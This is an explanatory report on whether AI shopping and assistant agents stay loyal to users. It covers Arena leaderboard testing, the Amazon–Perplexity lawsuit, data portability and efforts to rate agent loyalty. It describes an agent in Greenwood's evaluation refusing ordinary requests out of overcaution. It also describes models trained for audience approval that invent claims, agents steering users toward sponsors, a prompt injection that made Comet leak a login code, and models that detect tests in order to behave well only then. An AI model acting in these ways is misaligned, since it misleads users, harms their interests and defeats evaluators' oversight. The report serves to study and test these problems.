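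Private testing can also do more than exploit luck. If the versions really differ, the company learns which one voters like best, and fresh votes will confirm the choice. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of another model, both serious candidates for release, and these scored 1059 and 1097. Arena considers such selection a benefit because it "helps providers identify their best models". That is true if voters prefer the version that serves users best, but if they prefer the one that flatters them, testing selects for flattery, and counting the votes honestly won't correct this.

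Arena's later rule changes mainly address the chance that a high score was luck. From May 2025, if a company had privately tested more than ten versions at once, Arena marked the model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, applies a similar label to any model that has been tested anonymously. Arena has also published its ranking code and, since July 2025, kept a public log of changes to its methods. Companies may still test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting each company to a fixed number of private versions, for example three at a time.

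Arena has since added rankings for AI agents, which rely less on taste. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a score, revised in October 2026, for how reliably an agent issues commands to a computer. An AI judge decides whether each command failed. An agent can't improve this score by being charming, but the score doesn't measure whether the agent is loyal.

### Training models to win an audience

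A company could train a model directly on the outputs people prefer, instead of building 27 versions and picking the most popular. *Moloch's Bargain*, published in October 2025, tests the effects of this training on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

In the sales task, a model read a product description from Amazon and wrote two pitches. GPT-4o mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who chose between the pitches, and the researchers trained the model to write more like the winner. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The researchers did the same with campaign statements for simulated voters and posts about news events for simulated social media users. They then tested each model on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o checked the sales pitches for misrepresentation and the campaign statements and posts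 for disinformation.

The table gives the results for the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference to the model's appeal.

| Model and task | Win rate against its untrained version | Deceptive before training | Deceptive after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
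| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, but the percentages in the paper's abstract make the increases look more dramatic than they are. Qwen's 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media was an increase from about 17 deceptive posts in 1,024 to about 49. That is a serious change, but Llama's 14.0% rise in deceptive sales pitches was only about three more in 1,024. The abstract also pairs Llama's rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method, which raised deception by only 5.7%.

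The link between deception and success is also weak. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won hardly any more customers, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Competing for an audience therefore doesn't always reward lying. The training probably favoured vivid, specific claims, with the models sometimes inventing the specifics. For instance, one pitch for a watch case advertised its "soft and flexible silicone material", though the product description never mentioned silicone.

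Simulated customers may not behave like real ones, so the researchers also showed people pairs of pitches by Llama, one from before training and one from after. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, almost exactly the rate among the simulated customers. This is reassuring about the simulation, but it covers only one model and one task. It also doesn't show that deception persuaded people, since the checker found deception in very few of the pitches.

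A more important limitation is that neither the simulated customers nor the real people received a product. A buyer who expected silicone and got hard plastic could return the case and leave a bad review, so a company that trained its model on returns as well as sales would have a reason to keep the description accurate. Returns and reviews would not correct every kind of deception. One of the social media posts reported that a bombing in Quetta had killed 80 people, when the source article gave at least 78, and few readers would have had a reason to check.

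## Changing assistants: stored memory, habit and Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Some users notice when an assistant steers or flatters them, but their annoyance costs the provider money only if they can switch to another agent. Trying a rival chatbot takes minutes, as the rush to download Claude during the Pentagon dispute showed. Replacing an agent is more work if it has spent years learning a user's habits and holds her card details. The new agent also needs access to the shops where she buys things, and some shops don't want to allow it.

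### How many people use more than one assistant

For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked members of online technology communities which AI assistants they had actively used in the previous six months. Of the 170 who gave complete answers in late 2025, 82% named at least two and 53% named at least three. Awan and colleagues conclude that people treat assistants as interchangeable and can switch with almost no difficulty by opening another browser tab.

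The respondents were unusual, though, because most came from Reddit forums about AI and productivity tools, and four in five used AI daily. Awan and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of nearly 2,000 American tech workers by the research group Rethink Priorities. Its figures imply that users had an average of about 1.3 or 1.4 assistants among ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, compared with 1.9 among the 170. People outside the technology industry probably use fewer still. The question also didn't distinguish between an assistant someone opened a few times in the summer and one they used every day. The researchers never measured what people lost by switching, but inferred from the number of assistants they used that the loss was small.

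Answers to a question about prices are better evidence of whether users would leave. Of 69 paying ChatGPT users, 20% said they would switch to a competitor if the price rose by a quarter, which is $5 a month on a $20 subscription. Another 14% said they would give up AI tools altogether. The traveller whose agent books the more expensive hotel loses $7.50 a month, or $90 a year, so she would have more reason to leave if she knew. Suppose one in ten steered users notices each month and a third of those leave. About 3.3% of steered users would then leave each month, more than the 2.1% needed to protect a user who brings in $5. People threaten to cancel more often than they do it, but engaged chatbot users still seem to find it much harder to notice steering than to leave.

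Habit also makes it harder to change assistants. In the survey, 72% of ChatGPT's users had started with ChatGPT, and they rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.82 among those who had started with another assistant. Awan and colleagues suggest that people judge assistants by the one they got used to. Some of the gap may instead exist because people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it stopped using it, which removed them from the average. But if habit explains much of the gap, an equally good rival won't win over a long-standing user, and a rival that is slightly more faithful to its users may not either.

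### What an imported memory carries over

Asked which feature they most wanted, respondents most often named image and video generation, followed by an assistant that remembers them between conversations. Such memory also makes an assistant harder to leave. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect a general-purpose agent to be even harder to give up than a website, because it will have learned about its user over years of use. They saw this beginning when ChatGPT gained access to all of a user's past conversations and Gemini to her search history.

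Providers have an obvious reason to help a rival's customers switch. Anthropic has the user ask her old assistant to write out everything it remembers about her, then paste the answer into Claude. This carries over whatever fits into a page or two of text, such as her job, her allergies and her dislike of long answers. She still has to set up her email and calendar access, saved card details and scheduled tasks again. The pasted text also leaves out what the old assistant could find by searching through hundreds of past conversations. ChatGPT's users can download those conversations as a file, but the new assistant then has to work out which parts still matter.

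Under this method, the old provider's model writes the summary. A provider that wanted to keep its customers could make the summary vague, and a user who has forgotten what she told the assistant two years ago would struggle to notice what was missing.

An imported memory could also carry over the effects of steering. If the traveller's old agent has booked her into the same commission-paying chain for three years, its summary may list that chain as her preference, and even a perfectly loyal new agent would treat this as her own taste. The slanted questions in Li's test misled a second model similarly. A user who suspects her old agent of steering would do better to import her allergies and leave out the agent's account of what she likes to buy.

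How easily a user can change agents affects how faithful her agent stays, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose moving takes the traveller three hours, and she values her time at $30 an hour. The move costs her $90, which is also what steering costs her in a year. If she thinks there is only an even chance that the new agent is more loyal, she can expect to save $45 a year and break even after two years. She may well stay, even though she knows about the steering, and a provider that understands this can keep costing her about $90 a year. An import tool that cuts the move to half an hour reduces its cost to $15, which she could expect to recover in four months.

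Many people never choose an assistant. An employee uses the one her employer has bought. If it favours its provider's other products, she can complain, but only her employer can change the contract. About 9% of the ChatGPT users whom Awan and colleagues surveyed were on a team or enterprise plan. Other people use whichever assistant appears on the screen. Customers who wanted Rufus, Amazon's first shopping assistant, had to click an icon. Its successor, Alexa for Shopping, began answering queries in Amazon's search bar by default in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

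### Why two agents are harder to keep than two chatbots

The 82% who use several chatbots are weak evidence that people will keep several agents. Asking two chatbots the same question takes a minute and does no harm, but if the traveller tells two agents to book her a hotel, she gets two rooms. Each agent also needs standing access to her accounts, so using two means that two companies hold information a thief could use. And because each agent sees only part of what she does, both learn about her more slowly.

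She could let one agent do the buying and ask a second one only for quotes. The second agent wouldn't need her card or her email. But some prices and delivery dates appear only to customers who have logged in, and the second agent can't quote those if it isn't allowed to see them. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about whether a shop can keep out an agent that its own customer has sent.

### What Comet did, and how Amazon responded

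Perplexity, the AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. It works like any other browser but includes an optional agent, the Assistant. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains how the Assistant shops. The user tells it what to find. It takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. This lets it work inside the user's Amazon account and buy things for her.

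Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to keep its agents off the site about a year before the lawsuit. Perplexity agreed, but began sending them there again with Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Amazon sued on 4 November 2025. Its central complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), was that Perplexity committed computer fraud by not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person. Mondaq reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as a human user to get past technical barriers.

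Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against hacking, and it had a strong precedent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises a 2016 case between Facebook and a company called Power Ventures. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can shut out a third party even if users have willingly shared their passwords with it. A company that continues after receiving a letter telling it to stop is then breaking the law.

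Perplexity replied that it had never entered Amazon's computers and that the only relevant access was "by users of the Comet browser, not by Perplexity" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It compared the Assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that an ordinary browser only displays pages, and that Perplexity had said the Assistant behaved like an efficient human shopper.

Both companies also claimed to be protecting the customer. Amazon said Comet gave people a worse shopping and customer service experience. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon was stifling competition to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026).

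### How the courts ruled

On 9 March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney, relying on the Power Ventures case, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a court decides the whole case. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had collected there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order had little effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it a week later while considering Perplexity's appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

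At the June hearing, the judges kept returning to the question of who was entering Amazon's computers. According to a report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity goes in. He added that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy".

On 4 August the court threw out the injunction against Perplexity. The hacking law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and the judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the tool's help. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions, but that alone did not amount to accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law failed for the same reason. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges worried Amazon's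 theory could make criminals of ordinary people who use an agent.

Judge Milan Smith wrote in the opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place.

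This was the first time a federal appeals court had applied the hacking law to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). But the judges said their ruling covers only what "access" means in these two laws, on the facts before them. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, points out that if the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon might have a claim against her.

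Amazon soon pursued options the court had left open. Meta had just launched Muse, an agent that could also shop on Amazon, and had declined to remove Amazon from it. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, telling its users that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, notes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. In the new complaint Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, saying that server evidence contradicts what Perplexity told the judges. The judges had relied on a particular account of how Comet works, so the accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon can show that the account was wrong. As of late September 2026, the new complaint was pending.

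The August ruling may also help other agents less than it helped Comet, which runs on the user's own machine. Muse runs on a virtual computer in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Such an agent contacts Amazon from its provider's computers, so it is harder to argue that only the user is accessing the shop. Many agents run in the cloud so that they can keep working after the user closes her laptop.

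So a user can send an agent to Amazon without the agent's maker breaking the hacking law, at least if the agent works like Comet, but she has no right to make Amazon let it in.

### What Amazon stood to gain

Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot. Much of that money depends on shoppers seeing sponsored products, which an outside agent can skip. If agents cut those views by 1% and ad revenue fell in proportion, Amazon would lose about $680 million a year.

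Amazon also has its own agents, including Alexa for Shopping and, according to a report on LexisNexis, "Buy For Me", which buys products from other brands' shops for people using Amazon's app. Amazon therefore sends an agent to other companies' shops while turning their agents away from its own. It had blocked several AI companies' programs for collecting its pages well before it blocked Muse. The e-commerce writer Scot Wingo told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon wants to be "the front door" and not just "the back end of the internet".

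Alexa for Shopping is what Shahidi and colleagues call a bowling-shoe agent, one that a shop lends to its visitors. It may give excellent advice, and Amazon has good reason to keep its customers happy. But if it starts to favour sponsored products, Amazon's block stops customers from switching to an outside agent while they continue to shop there. They can still compare products by hand or take their own agent to another shop. Competition between shops is a check on Amazon, and a shop that admits outside agents could advertise the fact, but the check is weak for customers who have years of orders, a Prime membership and a saved address with Amazon.

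Even an agent that is independent of the shop may not be loyal to the user. Perplexity sold advertising in its own search engine until recently, and if Comet became the usual way to shop, the company would be well placed to charge for recommendations.

### The security case for keeping agents out

Amazon's objections would deserve attention even if it sold no advertising. It says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. A shop that can't tell an agent from a person will find it harder to distinguish a helpful agent from a thief with a stolen password, because both log in to somebody's account and buy things quickly. The shop also has to handle the returns if an agent repeatedly orders the wrong item.

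Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent has "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it can use them from secure storage without seeing them. This partly addresses the worry about passwords, but not the complaint that Muse fails to identify itself. Constantin reports that Meta did not respond when journalists asked about the block.

Agents also carry a risk that ordinary browsers don't. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page follows them as if they came from its user. In August 2025 the browser company Brave, a competitor of Perplexity, showed that instructions hidden in a Reddit comment could make Comet read a login code from the user's email and post it publicly. An agent with access to a user's email and bank card can do a lot of damage this way, and the user may blame the shop where the money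 went.

Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is partly fair, since a restaurant has to cook for the app's customers and gets the complaints when the food arrives cold. But Comet is more like a friend sent to collect a takeaway, because it orders through the customer's own Amazon account, while a delivery app does business with the restaurant in its own name.

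Most of the security argument supports making agents identify themselves, limiting how fast they can act, and asking the customer to confirm a purchase. It is a much weaker argument for a complete ban on outside agents, which also keeps out the safe ones and leaves the customer with an agent whose maker earns money from the products it recommends.

### The proposal for agent advocates

Kapoor and colleagues wrote *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* before Amazon sued Perplexity, but it could be read as a commentary on the case. They distinguish *platform agents*, which large platform companies or their challengers control and design in their own interests, from *agent advocates*, which users control and which act only for them, much as a lawyer represents one side. A platform agent instead stands between buyer and seller and takes something from both.

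Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to win by default. Platform companies already have the users, the data and billions of dollars of AI investment to recover, and their younger rivals hope to become platforms themselves. To change this, Kapoor and colleagues propose three kinds of measures:

- Governments should support capable open models and affordable computing power, so that a small company can build an agent without depending on a platform's goodwill.
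- Agents should have common standards for communicating, and credentials that show what they are and who answers for them. Independent clearinghouses would watch transactions between agents for fraud and collusion.
- Competition authorities should stop platforms from blocking users' agents, and perhaps require them to offer agents a proper technical connection. Users should also be able to take their data with them when they change providers.

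The open models make the proposal stronger than a call for more rivals. If the user or a company she trusts runs the model, no provider can secretly change it or add sponsors' names to its instructions. This comes close to the commitment that Theorem 6 assumes and that ordinary providers can't easily prove. It removes the party with a reason to slant the advice, though it doesn't guarantee that the advice is good.

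Kapoor and colleagues consider three groups of objections. Some critics may think that platform agents won't be much of a problem, because agents may stay unreliable, because shops and websites may obstruct them, or because people may simply find a platform's agent more convenient. The doubt about reliability is weaker now, since Amazon would be unlikely to sue over agents that couldn't shop. Obstruction has happened, but Amazon has made the problem worse by obstructing other companies' agents while promoting its own. The objection about convenience is the strongest. Kapoor and colleagues reply only that even some risk from platform agents is a reason to promote alternatives, which doesn't explain why people would choose a less convenient one.

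Other critics may doubt that agent advocates are feasible. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that an agent is loyal to its user, earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed, and a company that starts by building advocates may later find it more profitable to build something else. Kapoor and colleagues accept that these are serious obstacles, but argue that agents have an advantage over earlier challengers because they can work across existing platforms without waiting for everyone to join a new one. For example, an agent could combine a user's feeds from several social networks. That advantage disappears if platforms can block agents, so the proposal depends heavily on the rule against blocking.

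The last objections are that agent advocates would do nothing about criminals who misuse agents, agents that collude, or jobs. Kapoor and colleagues agree, and say they address only the harms of platform agents.

They agree with Amazon that an agent should identify itself. "You cannot govern what you cannot identify", they write. But Amazon also wants to be able to refuse an agent after it has identified itself. Whether Amazon should be able to do so is the main question for lawmakers, because an agent has little reason to identify itself honestly if doing so usually gets it blocked.

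### What portability rules require

Article 20 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives users a fairly good right to take their data with them. A person can ask a company for the personal data she has provided, in a machine-readable format, and can have it sent directly to another company where this is technically feasible. For an AI assistant, this should cover her messages and the files she has uploaded. According to European regulators' guidance, it doesn't cover what the company has inferred about her, which is much of what makes an old assistant hard to replace. She can ask to see those inferences under a separate right of access, though not necessarily in a form that a new assistant can use. The new provider doesn't have to accept any of this data.

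The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further for the largest platforms. Companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers must give users, and any third party a user authorises, free and continuous access to the data the user has provided or generated on the designated services. Amazon's marketplace is one of these services. A European customer can therefore give an outside agent her order history, which weakens Amazon's complaint that outside agents ignore what a customer has bought before. The right covers only data, so it doesn't oblige Amazon to let the agent place an order.

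Kapoor and colleagues note that the United States has no general federal privacy law. California's privacy law lets people obtain a portable copy of their data, which helps them switch to a new assistant but doesn't help that assistant gain access to an online shop.

The law can require more than this, as it does in banking. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a customer can authorise a licensed outside company to start payments from her bank account. The company has to identify itself to the bank, and the bank can refuse it only for objective reasons such as suspected fraud. A similar rule for shops would meet most of Amazon's security objections and still let customers bring their own agents. Somebody would also have to license the agents, and if the licence covered only security, customers could not learn from it whose interests an agent served.

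## Independent tests and ratings of an agent's loyalty

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests consumer products, is trying to work out how to test whether an AI agent is loyal. It runs a joint project, Loyal Agents, with Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. If the project succeeds, users could look up an agent's loyalty the way they look up a washing machine's reliability, without having to notice any steering themselves. The project has not yet rated any commercial agent, and as of early December 2026 nobody else appears to have published a loyalty rating of one.

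### What Loyal Agents has defined and built

Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* describes a loyal agent as one that puts its user's interests first and resists hidden kickbacks. The definition covers the company that provides the agent as well as the software. Consumer Reports wants safeguards in the company's rules, its handling of personal data, the instructions and tools it gives the agent, the agent's dealings with other agents, and the agent's handling of identity and payments.

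Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, an account of a workshop at Stanford Law School in April 2025, gives the example of Bob, who asks his agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent considers only what matters to Bob. It could still recommend the same dishwasher as an agent that favours the manufacturer paying the highest commission, because that manufacturer will sometimes make the best dishwasher for him. Loyalty depends on why the agent chose a product, which a tester can't tell from a single recommendation.

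This is a problem for the project's most concrete output so far, *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026). Greenwood drew up a sample contract under which a provider accepts several duties to its user, including a *duty of loyalty*, which requires it to put the user's interests first and avoid undisclosed conflicts. He then put together 47 test requests, 40 from consumers and seven from businesses, and ran them on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, after telling the model about its duties and spending limits. A larger model, GPT-4o, judged the answers.

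The model passed all seven business tests and 33 of the 40 consumer tests. Greenwood attributes all seven consumer failures to excessive caution. When asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the model replied that valuations were outside its authority. It also refused to recommend a restaurant. Few people would keep using an agent that refused such ordinary requests, even if it were loyal.

Only three of the 47 requests involved a conflict of interest that the scoring program could check. The model passed all three, but an agent that failed such tests a third of the time would still pass three in a row about 30% of the time. In one of the three, the model recommended televisions without explicitly mentioning any affiliates, and the program recorded that commissions had not influenced it, which one answer can't establish. An earlier, even more lenient version of the program passed an answer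 because it detected no commission, although the case didn't include one. Greenwood fixed this by marking such cases as not applicable.

Greenwood presents the results as a baseline for the method, not as a certificate for any agent. The test also measures agents against duties that the big providers haven't accepted. When he reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026, he found no duty of loyalty in any of them.

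The rating service is still a plan. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* says the project "will develop an open neutral rating service" and test loyalty in sandboxes, simulated environments where an agent can shop without buying anything. Consumer Reports' *Loyal Agents* lists benchmarks for the duty of loyalty among its milestones for the coming year.

### How a loyalty test works

To find out why an agent chose a product, a tester can change who profits from the choice and see whether the agent chooses differently. Suppose a tester writes many realistic hotel requests, each with five equally suitable hotels, and picks one at random as the target. In half of the trials the target pays the agent's provider a commission, and in the other half no hotel does. Prices, descriptions, the order of the list and everything else stay the same. Without a commission, the agent should pick the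 target about 20% of the time. If it picks the target 25% of the time when there is a commission, it is steering users toward the hotel that pays. Mistakes unrelated to the commission should be equally common in both halves, so they cancel out.

The number of trials needed in each half, or *arm*, depends on the two shares, p₁ and p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, it is about

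**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.25, this gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 trials per arm. The table shows how quickly the required number of trials grows as the steering becomes subtler. The last row uses the results for the neutral and persuading chatbots in the bookshop experiment.

| Share of sponsored choices without and with the incentive | Trials per arm |
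|---|---|
| 20% and 21% | 25,600 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 26.8% and 61.2% | 30 |

A tester can easily run 2,180 trials, half with a commission and half without, at a cost of about $1,100 if each trial costs an assumed 50 cents. A traveller who booked a hotel every week would need 21 years to make 1,090 bookings, and she couldn't switch off the commission to make the comparison.

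A rise of five percentage points would cost travellers $4.5 million over a million bookings like the one in the hotel example.

Regular testing could make honesty more profitable for the provider. When each user brought in $5 a month, honesty was more profitable once about 2.1% of steered users left each month. If a tester checks the agent every month, has an 80% chance of catching it steering users, and publishes the results, honesty is more profitable when at least about 2.6% of users leave after each exposure. For users who bring in 20 cents a month, about 66% would have to leave, so competition alone can't protect them even with an excellent tester.

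The tester could also gradually raise the target hotel's price and record the point at which the agent stops favouring it. A rating based on this would be easy to understand. For instance, an agent might favour the target hotel only when doing so costs the user less than $10 a night.

An outside tester usually can't control which hotels pay a commission. Wu and colleagues had this control in their flight experiment because they wrote the company's instructions, but they were therefore testing the models, not any company's agent. To test a commercial agent, a tester might persuade some hotels to join the provider's commission scheme at randomly chosen times, or compare the agent's choices before and after a hotel joins. If hotels in the scheme also send the agent better photographs or more reliable prices, the agent may have a good reason to prefer them, as the provider will certainly argue.

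Some conflicts don't fit this design. Testers can't randomly assign a product to a different owner, so it is harder to tell whether an agent favours its own company's software because of that ownership or because the software is good. And if testers vary only which hotel pays, with at least one paying in every trial, they will miss an agent that talks people into trips they don't need. To detect this, they also need trials in which no hotel pays.

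Testers also need to guard against false alarms. Among 100 loyal agents, two or three would look disloyal by chance, so a careful tester would repeat any test that suggests disloyalty before publishing the result. Testers should vary their requests too, because repeating one request a thousand times mostly shows how an agent handles that request.

### Agents that treat testers differently

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software recognised the tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI provider could do the same by having its agent behave well only when a conversation looked like a test. An agent might also learn to do this without anyone intending it, if training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that resembled tests.

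AI models can often tell when they are being tested. In the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both models and people found tests easier to spot when the AI was acting as an agent than when it was chatting. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and newer ones are probably better at this.

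Researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Testers can similarly check AI agents through ordinary accounts, using requests that real people have made, so that the test looks like normal use, such as a thousand travellers asking for a quiet room near a conference. A thousand identical requests from one new account, each listing exactly five hotels, would be recognisable as a test.

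Even a realistic test account lacks a real user's history. The models in the flight experiment recommended the expensive sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off, and a provider could go further by steering only people who have used its agent for years and rarely compare prices. There is some evidence from politics that answers depend on who is asking. *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* (Hsu, New York Times) describes work by three MIT researchers, who stress that it is too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. A separate MIT study of 16 million election answers led one of its researchers, Sarah Cen, to suggest that developers avoid personalised responses to political questions (Fortune, 2025). That would make chatbots fairer and easier to test. A shopping agent can't follow the same advice, since people want recommendations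 that suit their tastes.

Volunteers could solve part of this problem. If 2,180 people each sent one request from their own account, with a commission at stake in half of the requests, the tester would get an average over real users with real histories. Consumer Reports could recruit volunteers from its large membership. But an average wouldn't show which users are being harmed. If the agent raised the share of sponsored choices from 20% to 70% for a tenth of its users and left the rest at 20%, the overall share would be 25%, the same as if it had raised every user's share to 25%.

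### Updates and secretly substituted models

Unlike a washing machine tested by Consumer Reports, an agent can change the day after its test. The provider may update the model, rewrite its instructions or add a sponsor. Greenwood could not fix the exact dated version of the model he was testing, even with its maker's own developer tools. A loyalty rating therefore needs a date and regular repeat tests at times the provider can't predict.

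A provider could also advertise one model and secretly run a cheaper one. Anthropic's marketplace test suggests many users would miss this fraud. Researchers have developed a way to detect it by sending the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the advertised model. Because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary, the tester collects several from each and checks whether the two sets could plausibly have come from the same model.

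In their 2024 paper *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that such a test typically had about a 77% chance of detecting an altered model with an average of only ten answers per prompt. They then used it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's openly available Llama models in the summer of 2024, and eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had released. Customers of those eleven who thought they were getting exactly what Meta had released were mistaken, but the services weren't necessarily cheating. Many companies compress models to run them more cheaply, and compression can change the answers without making them noticeably worse.

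The test needs a trusted copy of the model, which is available for open models but not for Claude or ChatGPT. Outsiders can still compare a closed model's answers this month with last month's, but this shows only that something has changed, not whether the change matters.

A provider that expects to be tested can also make substitution much harder to detect. In their 2025 paper *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song examined several ways a provider could do this and concluded that detection methods based only on a model's text are weak against subtle or adaptive cheating. For example, if the provider substitutes the cheaper model in only one request in ten, the average difference shrinks to a tenth, and a tester who relies on averages needs roughly a hundred times as many samples. Seeing the probabilities the model assigned to each word helps, but many providers don't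 reveal them. Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that can prove cryptographically which model it is running.

Such proof would settle which model answered, but not what the provider had told it about sponsors, unless the hardware proved that too.

### What companies disclose

Testers need large samples partly because they have to infer from an agent's behaviour what its provider already knows. Someone who could read the agent's instructions and the provider's commission contracts might detect disloyalty in an afternoon.

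Companies publish little about tests of their agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, the latest edition of a project by researchers at several universities, documents what is publicly known about 30 prominent agents. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that for only four of the 30 had developers published formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself. According to *AI Agent Safety Transparency Gap* (2026), a blog post about the Index, developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and there was no evidence of independent testing for 23.

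The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the AI Agent Index's information about their agents. Only 23% had responded by publication, and the Index records substantive comments for just four of the 30 agents. Some of the other companies may test carefully without publishing the results. The Index is also about safety in general, and a company could publish an excellent report on dangerous behaviour without mentioning commissions.

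In theory, competition should bring this information out, because a provider with good results has a reason to publish them, and customers should then suspect providers that don't. This works only if customers notice which providers publish nothing, and few people read safety documents when choosing an agent. Disclosure also doesn't seem to be improving by itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a broader survey than the AI Agent Index, found that transparency about the underlying models declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

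### Seals of approval and who pays for them

Few users would read a test report that compares two conditions and gives a margin of error, but a seal on the agent's app would reach more of them. Consumer Reports has explored this idea with the GliaNet Alliance, a group that asks companies to pledge duties to their users. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a New York workshop where the two organisations and their guests discussed a certification scheme and looked at a mock-up of a seal.

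The organisers did not settle who would award the "Loyal Agent" mark. It might be Consumer Reports, a new professional association, or a movement like B Corp, which certifies companies that meet social and environmental standards. They planned further research on which seals work with consumers, and asked whether businesses and the public would want the mark at all.

The participants also disagreed about whether a seal should have three levels or a single standard that an agent either meets or doesn't. GliaNet's own pledge has three levels. DataPal's *The GliaNet Fiduciaries™ Pledge* describes the lowest as a duty of care, which mainly means protecting the customer's data and doing no harm. An agent that books a pleasant hotel for $90 more than necessary might well qualify. Three levels would encourage more companies to take part, but a traveller in a hurry probably won't look up a seal's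 level. She would learn more from a seal based on a single demanding standard, though perhaps hardly any agents would meet it at first.

Seals can attract untrustworthy companies. Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* that websites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of online privacy seals, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. TRUSTe did little to verify its applicants, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. A seal for loyal agents would run the same risk if it relied on a provider's promises.

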